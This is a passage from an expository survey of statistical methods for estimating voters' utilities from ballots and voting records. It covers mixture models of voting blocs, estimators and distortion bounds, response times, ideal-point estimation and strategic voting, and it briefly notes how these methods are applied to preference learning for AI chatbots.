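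Gormley and Murphy used this method on Irish elections, in which voters rank the candidates. They chose the number of blocs with a criterion that balances goodness of fit against the number of parameters. When they instead chose it by how well the model predicted ballots left out of the fitting, they nearly always got the largest number they tried, which they judged to be overfitting. They also allowed a "noise" bloc of voters who rank the candidates at random.

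For the presidential election of 1997 they had seven campaign polls and an exit poll. The two September polls fitted a single bloc. By the exit poll there were four, with these shares of support (the strengths, scaled to sum to 1):

| Bloc's share of voters | Banotti | McAleese | Nally | Roche | Scallon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 27% | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
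| 36% | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 14% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

The utility gap between two candidates is the logarithm of the ratio of their strengths. Voters in the bloc of 36% preferred McAleese, who won, to Banotti by ln(0.58/0.25), or 0.84 noise units. In the bloc of 27%, the same gap was between 4 and 5. So the second bloc probably felt more strongly, unless its members filled in the questionnaire more carefully.

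Allowing for several blocs also changed the estimates of how carefully people vote. In a variant of the model, each place on the ballot has its own dampening figure, which is 1 if voters choose as carefully as they do for first place and 0 if they choose at random. Gormley and Murphy fitted it to the votes in Dublin West, where nine candidates stood in the 2002 general election. With a single bloc, the figure fell to 0.44 at the fourth preference and then rose to 0.94 at the sixth and seventh. With fifteen blocs, the number their criterion selected, it fell steadily from 1 for the first two preferences to 0.15 for the eighth. The rise was probably due to disagreement between voters, which could only be represented in the single-bloc model as variation in care.

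A mixture model can fit the ballots exactly and still fail to measure how strong the voters' preferences are. For the 100 voters, two blocs of 55 and 45 reproduce the ballots exactly. But everyone in the bloc of 55 ranks the options A, B, C, so the likelihood keeps rising as the gaps between the options' estimated utilities grow, and the estimates increase without bound. The model explains all the variation in the ballots as disagreement between the blocs, which leaves no noise from which to estimate strength, and the value of B to the 55 remains as unknown as before. Something similar happened in the poll of 25 October 1997, where one bloc of 14% had a support of 1.00 for McAleese and 0.00 for everyone else.

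### Estimating the average without finding the blocs

A group that only wants to find the option with the highest welfare needs just the average utilities, so it might hope to estimate them without modeling the blocs separately. Two 2025 papers study this problem in training AI chatbots, where developers fit one utility function to many people's choices between pairs of answers. The statistical question is the same for voters.

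Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show that fitting a single model to everyone's choices can give the average utility the wrong sign. In their example, a large group slightly prefers a new option to the existing one and a minority strongly opposes it. Suppose 70% of people gain 1 noise unit from the new option and 30% lose 10, for an average loss of 2.3. The 70% choose the new option 73% of the time and the 30% almost never do, so it wins 51% of the choices and the fitted model gives it a small positive utility. The fitted utility would be practically the same if the minority lost 1,000 each.

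This happens because the logistic curve flattens out. Under an assumption about which pairs people compare, Aouad and colleagues prove that the fitted utilities are an average of individual utilities, weighted by the variance of each person's choices. The people who are surest of their preferences therefore count least. The variance is 0.25 for someone who chooses one of two options half the time, and about 0.01 for someone who chooses it 99% of the time.

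Their alternative, the sign estimator, picks the utilities that match the direction of as many individual choices as possible. It ranks the options correctly by average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. To test it, the researchers used a language model to simulate 200 people from their answers to a long survey, and compared estimates with the simulated people's true average. The sign estimator reduced the share of pairs on which the estimate favoured the wrong answer from 12% to 8%, although the simulated preferences did not satisfy the symmetry assumption. It also did better than mixtures of two, three or five blocs.

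Symmetry is a strong assumption for elections because it excludes the situation that worries people most about majority voting, in which a majority with mild preferences outvotes a minority with intense ones. If 70% of voters gain 1 and 30% lose 10, the new option still wins 51% of the choices, so the sign estimator, like majority voting, would favour it. The method also only ranks the options, without estimating how far apart they are.

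No method can avoid this problem completely. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that many comparisons from one person would reveal that person's utilities, up to a constant. But they prove that if each person makes only one comparison and utilities vary freely between people, electorates with different best options can produce exactly the same data.

### Voting rules when ballots are noisy

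Although noise makes individual ballots less reliable, it improves the worst case for some voting rules. Without noise, Borda has no upper limit on its distortion. Alipour and Goyal assume a very large electorate that votes according to the Plackett-Luce model, with utilities between 0 and 1. They prove that Borda and Copeland, the rule that elects the option with the most head-to-head wins, both have a distortion of at most

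β (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

however many options there are. This is about 2.16 at β = 1 and 5.07 at β = 5. Plurality does worse, because similar options split the vote. With 20 options and β = 5, its distortion can reach about 9.

An idealised case shows how noise helps. Suppose each voter's utilities sum to 1 and each voter picks an option at random, with probabilities equal to those utilities. An option's expected number of votes is then its total utility, so in a large electorate the option with the most votes is the best one. Caragiannis and Procaccia proposed this scheme, and Gölz and colleagues started from it.

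Under logistic choice, votes are only approximately proportional to utility gaps. With β = 5, a voter with a gap of 1 between two options has a 99.3% chance of choosing the better one, 49 percentage points more than a coin toss. A hundred voters with gaps of 0.01 have the same total at stake, but they add 1.25 points each, or 125 points together, so they count 2.53 times as much. Gölz and colleagues use this flaw to prove a lower limit on distortion, equal to half the formula above. The limit applies to every rule if each voter makes one comparison, and otherwise to every rule that seldom elects an option that loses all its head-to-head contests. Maximal lotteries, a rule that draws the winner at random, reaches the limit exactly.

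| β | Lower limit (Gölz and colleagues) | Borda, upper bound (Gölz and colleagues) | Borda and Copeland, upper bound (Alipour and Goyal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 2.16 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 | 10.0 |

The 2026 bound improves on the 2025 bound for Borda only when β is above about 3.8. In noisier electorates the 2025 bound is lower, and it shows that Borda comes close to the best possible guarantee. All the figures rise with β, because careful voters reveal less about how strong their preferences are. Very noisy ballots also have a drawback, because the guarantees hold only for large electorates. At β = 0.1, even if every voter had the strongest possible preference for the same candidate, that candidate would get only 52.5% of the vote, and distinguishing that from a tie with reasonable confidence would take about 1,600 voters.

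These results help more with choosing a rule than with choosing an option. Copeland and Borda have the same guarantee, but on the ballots of the 100 voters Copeland elects A, which beats both B and C by 55 to 45, while Borda elects B.

The guarantee also requires every voter to have the same β, and the errors to follow the Gumbel distribution and be independent across voters. A false rumour that pushed many voters the same way would break this independence, and the bound would no longer hold. Alipour and Goyal raise the further difficulty that voters in the model respond to differences in utility, while distortion is a ratio. If everyone values one option at 0.1 and another at 0.01, the first is ten times as good, but with β = 5 the second still gets 39% of the vote.

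### Response times

All these methods need an assumption about the errors. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that if the errors can have any distribution with an average of zero, we can infer nothing about the options' utilities from a vote share, not even which option's is higher. In one of their examples, people with varying attitudes to risk choose between a sure payment of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of 20. Sixty per cent take the sure payment, yet the gamble has the higher average utility, because the people who prefer it do so strongly.

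They propose recording how long people take to choose. Psychologists have found since the 1930s that people decide faster when the options are further apart in value to them. If this holds, quick answers suggest large differences in utility, so response times provide information about the distribution of utilities that the choices alone do not.

The resulting test compares how many people have chosen A and how many have chosen B by each moment after the question appears. If A is never behind in this running count, A has the higher average utility, whatever the shape of the noise. A final vote of 73 to 27 for A is not enough. If ten of B's 27 supporters answered within two seconds and only six of A's 73 did, B was ahead at that point, and the test is inconclusive because B's supporters may be a minority that cares a great deal.

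Response times can also rank gaps by size if the noise is symmetric. Suppose that A beats B with 73% of the vote and the average gap is v. The 27% who choose B have a perceived gap below zero, so by symmetry another 27% have a gap above 2v. They are the fastest 37% of A's supporters (27/73), so the time by which 37% of A's supporters have answered is the time that a person with a gap of 2v would take. A researcher can find the corresponding time for A against C, using the percentile that fits that vote. The pair with the shorter time has the larger average gap.

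The original method was designed for one person who answers the same question many times. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2025), in *Who Likes It More?*, adapt it to surveys where each person answers once, by treating the random errors as differences between people. They first checked it on questions with known answers, such as which of two lines is longer, and then put questions about inequality, gender discrimination and environmental policy to a representative British sample. In almost 40% of these questions, the response times contradicted a statistically significant difference between groups that the vote shares alone showed. The researchers suspect that in several cases respondents gave the answer they thought respectable.

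The adapted method adds up preferences across people, so it needs utilities in comparable units. Comparing two groups also requires strength of preference to relate to response speed in the same way in both. Older people, for example, tend to answer more slowly. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani recommend correcting for this but did not do so. A committed party supporter may also answer quickly out of habit.

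Researchers can at least use response times to test the standard assumptions about noise. Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, did this for survey questions with graded answers, such as how happy people are, and found that the usual assumptions held for some common questions but not for others. Paper ballots don't record how long voters take, but software for online polls usually does already, so keeping the data takes almost no extra effort.

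## Using a record of past votes

All the methods so far use ballots from a single vote. Parliaments, company boards, cooperatives and online communities often keep records that link many votes to the same voter. Suppose such a record shows that people who voted for a tax cut also tended to vote against a new library. Their attitude to public spending may explain both choices, and a researcher who can estimate that attitude can also estimate how much they would like a public swimming pool, although nobody has voted on one.

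Political scientists usually estimate utilities from past votes by placing voters and policies on a common scale, such as one from left to right. A voter's ideal point is the position the voter likes best, and utility falls as outcomes move away from it. Researchers then look for the positions that make the recorded votes most probable.

### From distances to votes

Suppose that a voter's ideal point is x. If a bill passes, policy will be at y, and if it fails, policy will be at n. When utility is minus the squared distance from the ideal point, the voter's gain from passing the bill is

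−(x − y)² + (x − n)² = 2(y − n)x + n² − y²

The x² terms cancel, so the gain changes in a straight line as x changes. Now add a random error to the utility of each outcome, as in the random utility model. With Gumbel errors of scale s, the probability of a yes vote is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + βx))), where α = (n² − y²)/s and β = 2(y − n)/s

Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) give this derivation in *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma Identity* and note that the formula is also standard in educational testing. There, x is a student's ability, α reflects how easy a question is, and β measures how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones.

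If a bill has yes at 1 and no at 0, and s = 1, a voter at x gains 2x − 1 when it passes. A voter at 0.4 loses 0.2 if the bill passes and votes yes with probability 0.45. A voter at 0.9 gains 0.8 and votes yes with probability 0.69. A voter at the midpoint, 0.5, is indifferent between the two outcomes.

With many voters and many bills, the researcher can estimate everything together:

1. Give each voter a provisional position, such as −1 for members of a left-wing party and 1 for members of a right-wing one.
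2. For each bill, find the α and β that make the votes on it most probable, given the voters' positions.
3. For each voter, find the position that makes that voter's choices most probable, given every bill's α and β.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the positions stop changing.

The quantity α + βx is then the voter's utility gap between the bill's two outcomes, in units of noise. As with a single ballot, the votes don't determine the stakes and the noise separately, so the fit doesn't show how far apart the outcomes are. For example, a bill with yes at 1.5, no at −0.5 and errors twice as large has the same α and β as the bill above, although everyone has twice as much at stake.

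### Fixing the scale

The positions are also partly a matter of convention. Adding 10 to every voter's position and every outcome leaves all the distances unchanged. Doubling them all makes the squared distances four times as large, but the probabilities stay the same if the errors are also four times as large. Multiplying them all by −1 swaps left and right without changing any probability. Researchers therefore usually give the positions a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and choose one voter who must be placed on the right. With two policy scales, rotating the whole map also leaves the distances unchanged, and Jackman (2001) discusses how this complicates estimation.

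This kind of convention limits comparisons. If a researcher scales two parliaments separately, both have a standard deviation of 1 by construction, even if members of one disagree far more than members of the other. Comparing the two requires some voters or bills in common.

Voters who always take the same side pose another problem. Suppose someone votes yes on ten bills like the one above. The probability of ten yes votes keeps rising as x increases, so the best-fitting position is infinite. A prior, which is an assumption made before seeing the votes about how positions are distributed, solves this. If the prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable position is 1.69 after ten yes votes and 2.65 after a hundred. With a standard deviation of 2, it is 2.27 after ten yes votes. The votes show that this voter is well to the right, but the estimate of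 how far depends largely on the prior.

### From legislators to ordinary voters

Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal made this kind of estimation a standard tool in the 1980s with NOMINATE, a method they applied to the US Congress. NOMINATE uses a bell-shaped utility function instead of squared distance. *Practical issues in implementing and understanding Bayesian ideal point estimation* credits it with revolutionising research on Congress, and describes the later move to models from educational testing, which researchers fit with priors.

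The best-known of these comes from Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*. It uses squared distance with normal errors, and its priors allow it to work for a legislature of any size, any number of votes, and members with extreme records. According to *Quadratic utility model*, notes from Voteview, the website that publishes NOMINATE scores, the prior for ideal points is standard normal. The prior for the bills' parameters is normal with a variance that is typically 25, so it barely constrains them.

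An ordinary voter's record may contain only five choices, compared with hundreds for a member of Congress. Five yes-or-no choices can form only 32 patterns, so the method could place a million voters at no more than 32 points. Lewis (2001), in *Estimating Voter Preference Distributions from Individual-Level Voting Data*, therefore estimated how positions are distributed across the electorate without first estimating each voter's position. His method assumes a distribution, calculates how often each pattern of votes should occur by averaging over all possible positions, and adjusts the distribution until the predicted frequencies match the observed ones. Lewis used it to study support for the presidential candidates of 1992 and the realignment of American voters and parties over abortion since 1973.

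The distribution of positions is often enough for choosing an option, because social welfare is a sum over voters and does not depend on who holds which position. Predicting what a particular member of a cooperative would think of a proposal requires more information.

### Protest votes and margins of error

In the model, the probability of a yes vote rises or falls steadily from one end of the scale to the other, so the model can't represent a bill that the far left and the far right both oppose. When a left-wing legislator votes against a left-of-centre bill because it doesn't go far enough, the vote counts as evidence of conservatism.

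*ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2025) examines the case of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who supports the Green New Deal and the abolition of the immigration enforcement agency ICE. NOMINATE ranked her as more conservative than 69% of Democrats in the 116th House of Representatives. In 2021 she and five allies voted with many Republicans against an infrastructure bill, in protest at what they saw as weak commitment to a larger social spending bill. The paper adds a shift parameter γ for each vote, so the vote's probability depends on α + βx + γ. A penalty keeps γ at zero unless the vote is very surprising given the rest of the member's record. This change moves Ocasio-Cortez to the progressive wing of the party.

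If the penalty is too small, the method will treat many sincere votes as protests, and the remaining record will make the voter look more consistent than they are. A researcher should therefore check whether voters gave reasons for the votes that the method flags.

Margins of error matter more for ordinary voters than for legislators, who have longer records. If the researcher knows α and β for every bill, and all the bills are like the one above, the standard error for a voter at 0.5 is 1/√N after N votes. That is 0.32 after ten votes and 0.1 after a hundred, on a scale where passing the bill moves policy by 1. For a voter at 2.5, the standard error is still 0.38 after a hundred votes, because this voter nearly always votes yes, so each vote adds little information.

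When the bills' parameters are also unknown, researchers often estimate standard errors by simulating the whole voting record many times and refitting the model each time, which is slow. The 2026 paper by Seo and colleagues gives a faster approximation. On votes from the 112th Congress, its standard errors closely matched those from the simulations.

### From positions to utilities

Once a researcher has a voter's position, they can use a distance formula to calculate the voter's utility for any option whose position is also known. The choice of formula can change which option is best. In *Euclidean Ideal Point Estimation From Roll-Call Data via Distance-Based Bipartite Network Models*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) object to squared distance because it does not behave like a distance. The squared distance is 1 from 0 to 1 and 1 from 1 to 2, but 4 from 0 to 2, which is more than the sum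 of the two steps. Both NOMINATE and the model of Clinton and colleagues have this property. In a simulated legislature with four factions, both methods squeezed the factions into two party blocs.

Lee and colleagues instead use ordinary straight-line distance and place voters and bills on the same map. In the 118th House, their model predicted votes about as well as the older models. Their objection mainly concerns measuring party unity or finding factions. A utility function doesn't have to behave like a distance, and a voter may well mind the second step away from the ideal point more than the first. For estimating utilities, the important question is how fast the loss grows with distance from the ideal point.

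The 100 voters show how much can depend on the answer. Suppose that past votes put the 55 who rank A, B, C at 0.1, and that A stands at 0, B at 0.9 and C at 1. On a scale from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best, the two formulas give:

| Loss | A | B | C | Value of B to the 55 | Welfare of B | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 56.7 | B |
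| Plain distance | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.125 | 51.9 | A |

A's welfare is 55 under both formulas. A voter who makes no mistakes would vote the same way under either, because squaring never changes which of two distances is larger. Noisy votes could in principle show which formula is right, because under plain distance the chance of a yes vote stops rising once a voter is beyond both outcomes. But the evidence for this comes from the voters furthest out, so it is safer to calculate welfare both ways. If B stood at 0.6 instead, the 55 voters would value it at 0.7 under squared distance and 0.5 under plain distance, and B would win easily under both.

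Researchers also estimate positions from campaign donations, campaign websites, speeches and social media. For American congressional candidates, these measures agree strongly across all candidates but only weakly within each party, so they separate Democrats from Republicans but differ on who the moderates are. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (Meisels, Huang and Tang, 2026) combines them by calculating the distance between each pair of candidates in each source, then finding the positions that best reproduce all these distances together. The method works even if a source lacks some candidates, and the sources can use different units.

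An organisation could combine its members' past votes with survey answers in the same way, but the result contains only what the sources have in common. If members vote strategically and answer surveys honestly, a consensus of the two will be a compromise between a bad measure of their utilities and a good one.

### What a finite record can refute

In *Rationalizable voting*, Kalandrakis (2010) shows how much of an estimate comes from the votes and how much from the assumed formula when voters make no mistakes. Utility need only be single-peaked, meaning that it falls on both sides of the ideal point but may fall faster on one side.

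If the positions of the outcomes are known, some records are inconsistent with single-peaked preferences. With such preferences, someone who chose 0 over 0.4 must have an ideal point below 0.4, and someone who chose 1 over 0.6 must have one above 0.6, so no voter could do both. When all outcomes lie on one scale, checking every pair of votes finds every contradiction. With two or more scales, a contradiction may involve four or more votes, and Kalandrakis gives a fast algorithm for checking a record.

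Records that pass the test still restrict the ideal point. A voter who chose 1 over 0, and 0.5 over 2, must have an ideal point between 0 and 2. If utility falls at the same rate on both sides, the range narrows to between 0.5 and 1.25. The narrower range depends on this assumption of symmetry, which these votes cannot test. A finite record also cannot show whether each further step away from the ideal point lowers utility by more than the one before. Kalandrakis proves that any record that fits some single-peaked function also fits one with that property.

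Most analyses of roll calls estimate the positions of the bills from the same votes they use to estimate the voters' ideal points. Without further assumptions, any set of ideal points then fits any voting record. The two outcomes of the first bill could lie on either side of all the voters, the outcomes of the second bill further out on both sides, and so on. Each voter could then prefer either outcome of any bill, because utility may fall quickly for a stretch on one side of the ideal point and slowly on the other. When a computer program reports precise positions, that precision depends on the assumed symmetry of the utility function and the assumed shape of the noise.

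Knowing that the same option appeared in two votes sometimes helps. Suppose that three voters choose between a and b and then between a and c. One prefers c to a and a to b, another prefers b to a and a to c, and a third likes a least. Each option is some voter's last choice, but the middle option on a single scale can never be anyone's last choice, so no arrangement on one scale fits all three voters. With two scales, even this restriction disappears.

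The best remedy is to use votes whose outcomes have natural positions, such as votes on sums of money. A club that has voted on annual fees of £20, £30 and £50 knows how far apart those options are.

### How much linking votes helps

Linked votes on related bills can separate noise from disagreement, as asking a voter the same question twice does. Suppose that two bills, both like the one above, each get 50% of the vote. If all the voters stand at 0.5, 25% will vote yes on both bills, compared with 45% if half stand at −1 and half at 2.

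Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, worked out how many linked choices are needed. They describe each option by a list of d features, such as its cost or how much green space it provides. A voter's type is a list of weights, and the voter's utility for an option is the sum of each weight times the matching feature. They assume the researcher can choose comparisons freely, so the difference between the two options can point in any direction. They also scale every voter's type to the same length.

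Under these assumptions, one comparison per voter is enough to find the average type. The researcher asks each voter about a random direction of change, averages the directions over all voters (replacing a direction with zero if the voter said no), and divides by a constant that depends only on d. With two features the constant is 1/π. This works because a voter says yes to every direction within a right angle of their own type, and the average of those directions points the same way as the type. The average type then gives the average utility of any option, including those nobody has voted on.

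Gölz and colleagues prove an impossibility result for the case where each person makes one comparison. It does not apply here, because Ge and colleagues consider only utilities that are weighted sums, with types of equal length.

One comparison per voter doesn't reveal how much voters disagree. If one town is split evenly over whether to raise or lower taxes, and another over whether to build more houses, any single proposal gets about half the votes in both. The towns' answers differ if each person is asked about two packages that both raise taxes, one allowing slightly more building and the other slightly less. People in the first town give the same answer to both, while people in the second give opposite answers. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per voter identify the whole distribution of types, and that this still holds under some kinds of random error in voters' answers.

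In practice, the number of voters limits how much of the distribution the researcher can estimate. The number needed to estimate the average type grows in proportion to d. The number needed to estimate the spread grows at the same rate, apart from a small factor, if each voter answers two questions. For the next level of detail, such as whether a minority holds unusually strong views in one direction, the number known to be enough grows like d² if each voter answers three questions, but like d¹¹ if each answers two. These are upper limits, so the real requirement may be lower.

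The assumptions are hard to meet with past votes, because somebody decided which proposals to put forward, so the comparisons were not freely chosen. The theorem is therefore a better guide to designing a poll than to interpreting past votes. Giving all types equal length is also a calibration convention, and it affects how much each voter counts. For example, squared-distance utility on one scale fits the framework, with a voter at x placing weights of 2x on an outcome's position and −1 on the square of its position. Scaling these weights to length 1 divides the utilities of a voter at 2 by about 4.1 and leaves those of a voter at 0 unchanged, so extreme voters count for less.

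### When only the totals survive

Secret ballots usually leave only vote totals for each polling district. *Identification and estimation of preference distributions when voters are ideological* (Merlo and de Paula, 2015) shows how to recover the distribution of voters' positions from these totals if every voter chooses the nearest candidate and the candidates' positions are known. Suppose that three parties at −0.6, 0.2 and 0.8 win 30%, 45% and 25% of the vote. The first party's voters are those to the left of −0.2, the midpoint between −0.6 and 0.2, so 30% of voters are to the left of −0.2. By the same reasoning, 75% are to the left of 0.5. Another district with candidates at different positions adds more points on the distribution, and with enough districts the full distribution can be recovered.

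With two policy scales, the midpoints become lines that divide the map into regions, one around each candidate. Each candidate's vote share is the share of voters in their region. Merlo and de Paula prove that enough variation in the candidates' positions identifies both the distribution of voters and the relative importance of the two scales. They estimate both by simulating voters from a trial distribution, counting how many fall in each region, and adjusting the distribution until the counts match the election results.

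They applied this to the 1999 European Parliament elections, using results from 693 districts in ten countries. The parties' positions came from roll calls in the Parliament, on one scale from left to right and another from opposition to support for European integration. If a difference of one unit on the left-right scale counts as a squared distance of 1, a difference of one unit on the Europe scale counts as only 0.29. The two scales also interact, so for a voter at the centre, a party one unit to the right is closer if it is also one unit more pro-European, at a squared distance of 0.66 instead of 1. Predicted and actual vote shares had a correlation of 0.84.

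Some of the estimates look less convincing. The model puts the average Portuguese voter at 1.54 on the European scale, while the most pro-European party group in Portugal stood at 0.48. Votes show only that these people are beyond the last dividing line, and how far beyond depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. In typical districts the model also puts about 64% of voters to the right of zero, while fewer than 40% of people in a 1999 survey placed themselves on the right. Merlo and de Paula caution that the two scales are not directly comparable.

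The method also assumes that, once the researcher controls for a district's age structure, sex ratio, income and unemployment, the parties' positions are unrelated to its voters' preferences. A party that adapts its programme to local opinion violates this assumption. Even if all the assumptions hold, the method gives voters' positions, and hence their rankings of the candidates, but not how much more they value one candidate than another, because Merlo and de Paula allow each voter's utility to fall with distance at any rate.

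American districts with two candidates provide even less information. One percentage per precinct cannot determine both the centre and the spread of its voters' positions. Nahm, Pentland and Krafft (2016), in *Inferring Population Preferences via Mixtures of Spatial Voting Models*, therefore assume that precincts fall into a few groups, each with a single distribution of voters shared by all its precincts. This is similar to the mixture models for blocs, but it groups precincts instead of voters. They used four groups, with candidates' positions estimated from campaign donations, and fitted the model to congressional elections in Texas, New York and Ohio from 2006 to 2010.

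The model's estimates for congressional districts had correlations of 0.31 and 0.25 with people's descriptions of their own politics in surveys, and 0.41 with a measure that pools many surveys. That pooled measure had correlations of 0.65 and 0.72 with the same descriptions. So the model's estimates reflect real differences between districts but are much less accurate than a good survey, and its finding that voters are more spread out than candidates deserves caution.

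Anonymised ballot records give more detail than vote totals but less than roll calls. Some American counties release a file with one line per ballot, showing how an unnamed voter marked every contest from president to local propositions. These files link a voter's choices within one election, as Lewis's method requires, but not from one election to the next. An unusual combination of votes in a small precinct may also reveal who cast it, so officials have to merge or withhold some records. Kendall and Matsusaka (2025), in *The Common Good and Voter Polarization*, note that relatively few studies have used ballot propositions to estimate preferences, although propositions link votes to policies more clearly than candidate elections do.

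### What a record leaves out

A voting record covers only the questions that came to a vote. If a council has voted many times on taxes and never on policing, its members' positions on taxes may be a poor guide to their views on policing. The model will still estimate their utilities for policing options if the researcher places those options on the same scale, but the estimates depend on the assumption that one scale covers both subjects.

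Voters also change their minds. A voter who stood at −1 for the first half of the record and at 2 for the second half will have voted yes about half the time on bills like the one above, and the model will place them at 0.5, a position they never held. Estimating a separate position for each period avoids this but leaves fewer votes per estimate. It also requires some fixed reference to show whether the voters or the bills have moved. As a reference, Kendall and Matsusaka used propositions that appeared on the California ballot more than once, such as a requirement to notify parents before a minor's abortion, which Californians voted on in 2005, 2006 and 2008.

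Their main subject is how ideology can also be confused with shared judgements about what is good for everyone. If a proposal would pay for flood defences with a property tax, voters may disagree about the tax because their interests differ, but they may also agree that flooding is bad and vote according to how well they expect the defences to work. In the earlier example, a voter at 0.4 has a gain of −0.2 from the bill. If this voter also expects a common benefit worth 1, the total gain is 0.8, the same as for a voter at 0.9 who expects no such benefit. The two will vote identically, so a model based only on distance will put the first voter in the wrong place.

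Kendall and Matsusaka estimated both parts from surveys on 168 California propositions between 1986 and 2020. Each respondent answered about three questions, so the researchers inferred each person's ideology from characteristics such as age, education, county and party. They concluded that 74% of voters gave the common good substantial weight. On average, removing that weight would have changed a voter's choices as much as moving the voter 63% of the way from the median Democrat to the median Republican.

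The conclusion depends on an assumption that cannot be tested using the votes. A landslide may occur because a proposal offered a benefit nearly everyone recognised, or because the status quo was so extreme that nearly everyone was closer to the proposal. Kendall and Matsusaka assume that the midpoint between a proposal and the status quo is more often near the centre than at the extremes, which makes the common benefit the more likely explanation. They defend this assumption by arguing that an extreme status quo tends to attract proposals that move policy back towards the middle. Their results held when they changed several other parts of the model.

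The distinction matters for predicting how people would vote on something new. A voter who supported flood defences out of ideology will probably support similar spending elsewhere, but one who did so because they expected the defences to work could change their vote after reading an engineer's report, even though they still want the same things.

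## Correcting for strategic votes and abstention

The models of past votes assume that, apart from random errors, people vote for the outcome they like best. Strategic voters sometimes don't, and treating such a vote as sincere puts the wrong option first in that voter's estimated preferences. People who abstain leave no vote to interpret, but ignoring them omits people whose preferences may differ from those of voters.

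### The strategic voter's rule

When the option with the most votes wins, a single vote changes the result only if it makes or breaks a tie for first place. Suppose that options k and l are level. One more vote for k turns a coin toss into a win for k, which is worth half the difference between u_k and u_l. If k is one vote behind l, a vote for k turns a win for l into a coin toss, which is worth the same amount. A strategic voter therefore chooses the option k with the highest score, where

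Score of k = sum over all rivals l of T_kl × (u_k − u_l)

and T_kl is how likely the voter thinks a tie or near tie between k and l is. Only the relative sizes of these beliefs affect the choice, so we can scale them to add up to 1.

Suppose that a voter values three options at 1, 0.7 and 0. The polls show the favourite in last place, so the voter puts the chance of a tie at 0.05 for the first and second options, 0.15 for the first and third, and 0.8 for the second and third. The scores are

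First option: 0.05 × (1 − 0.7) + 0.15 × (1 − 0) = 0.165

Second option: 0.05 × (0.7 − 1) + 0.8 × (0.7 − 0) = 0.545

The voter votes for the second option instead of the favourite. The third option scores −0.71. A voter's worst option cannot have a positive score, because every difference in its sum is negative.

If we don't know the voter's beliefs, we can conclude from a vote for B only that B isn't the voter's worst option. Of the six possible rankings of three options, two remain if we know the voter is sincere, and four remain if the voter may be strategic.

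Ballots don't record voters' beliefs, but if we do know them, we can learn more from a strategic vote than from a sincere one. With the beliefs above, the voter switches to the second option whenever it is worth more than 0.28. Suppose a misleading poll gave these beliefs to the 55 voters who rank A, B, C. They would all vote for B if they valued it at 0.9 and for A if they valued B at 0.1, but their sincere rankings would be the same in both cases.

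### Strategic voting in Japanese elections

Strategic voters usually vote for their favourite when it is a frontrunner, so there can be many more strategic voters than misaligned votes (votes for an option other than the favourite). Kawai and Watanabe (2010), in *Inferring Strategic Voting*, point out that earlier studies, which put strategic voting at 3% to 17%, measured misaligned votes instead. They tried to estimate both quantities from published election results.

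They used data from the 2005 election to Japan's House of Representatives, in which 300 districts each elected one member by plurality, and studied the 175 districts with three or four candidates. The candidates belonged to the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), the Democratic Party of Japan (DPJ), the Communist Party, or a group of former LDP politicians who opposed privatising the post office. Districts contained about nine municipalities on average, and the researchers had the votes, incomes, education levels and ages for each municipality.

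In this model, a voter's utility for a candidate falls with the squared distance between the voter and the candidate's party on a single scale, and also depends on the candidate's experience and local roots. An unknown share of voters are strategic and the rest are sincere. Everyone in a district holds the same beliefs about how likely ties are, since they see the same news and polls. These beliefs can take any values, as long as ties involving a stronger candidate are considered at least as likely as ties involving a weaker one.

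Comparing towns within a district gives information about preferences. Suppose two towns are alike except that one has more residents over 65, and party A gets 5 points more there. If voters think A has a good chance of winning, both its sincere and strategic supporters vote for it, and a modest effect of age on preferences would explain the difference. If they think A has no chance, only its sincere supporters vote for it. With three quarters of voters strategic, the share of residents whose favourite is A would then have to differ by 20 points. Voters' beliefs about A's chances are unknown, so the data give only a range for the effect of age.

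Comparing districts can help estimate how many voters are strategic. Suppose two liberal towns have similar populations, but one is in a liberal district and the other in a conservative district. Each district has a liberal, a centrist and a conservative candidate. If everyone voted sincerely, the towns' results would differ only by chance. But strategic voters in the conservative district may think the liberal cannot win and vote for the centrist. Suppose 40% of each town prefers the liberal, but only 30% votes for the liberal in the conservative district. Then a quarter of the liberal's supporters there are strategic if all the strategic ones switched, or three quarters if only a third of them did.

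Kawai and Watanabe turned these comparisons into a bounds estimator, which looks for every set of values that the data cannot rule out:

1. In each district, measure how a party's vote share changes across municipalities with a characteristic such as the share of residents over 65.
2. Choose trial values for the voters' preferences and the share of strategic voters, and simulate the votes under each set of beliefs that the model allows.
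3. Take the same measurement from the simulated votes, and note the smallest and largest results.
4. Average over districts, and keep the trial values if the average from the real votes lies between the smallest and largest averages from the simulations.
5. Repeat with other trial values. Those that survive form the estimated range.

Kawai and Watanabe (2013) estimate that between 63.4% and 84.9% of voters were strategic, and that between 1.4% and 4.2% of those strategic voters cast misaligned votes, meaning votes for a candidate other than their favourite. The abstract of the 2010 version also gave misaligned votes as a share of strategic voters, but the body gave them as a share of all voters. Whichever share the published range describes, it implies that at least 95% of voters chose their favourite. Earlier versions had different estimates. The range for strategic voters was 68.2% to 82.7%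 in a 2009 version and 75.3% to 80.3% in the 2010 version, and the range for misaligned votes was 2.2% to 7.4% in 2009 and 2.4% to 5.5% in 2010.

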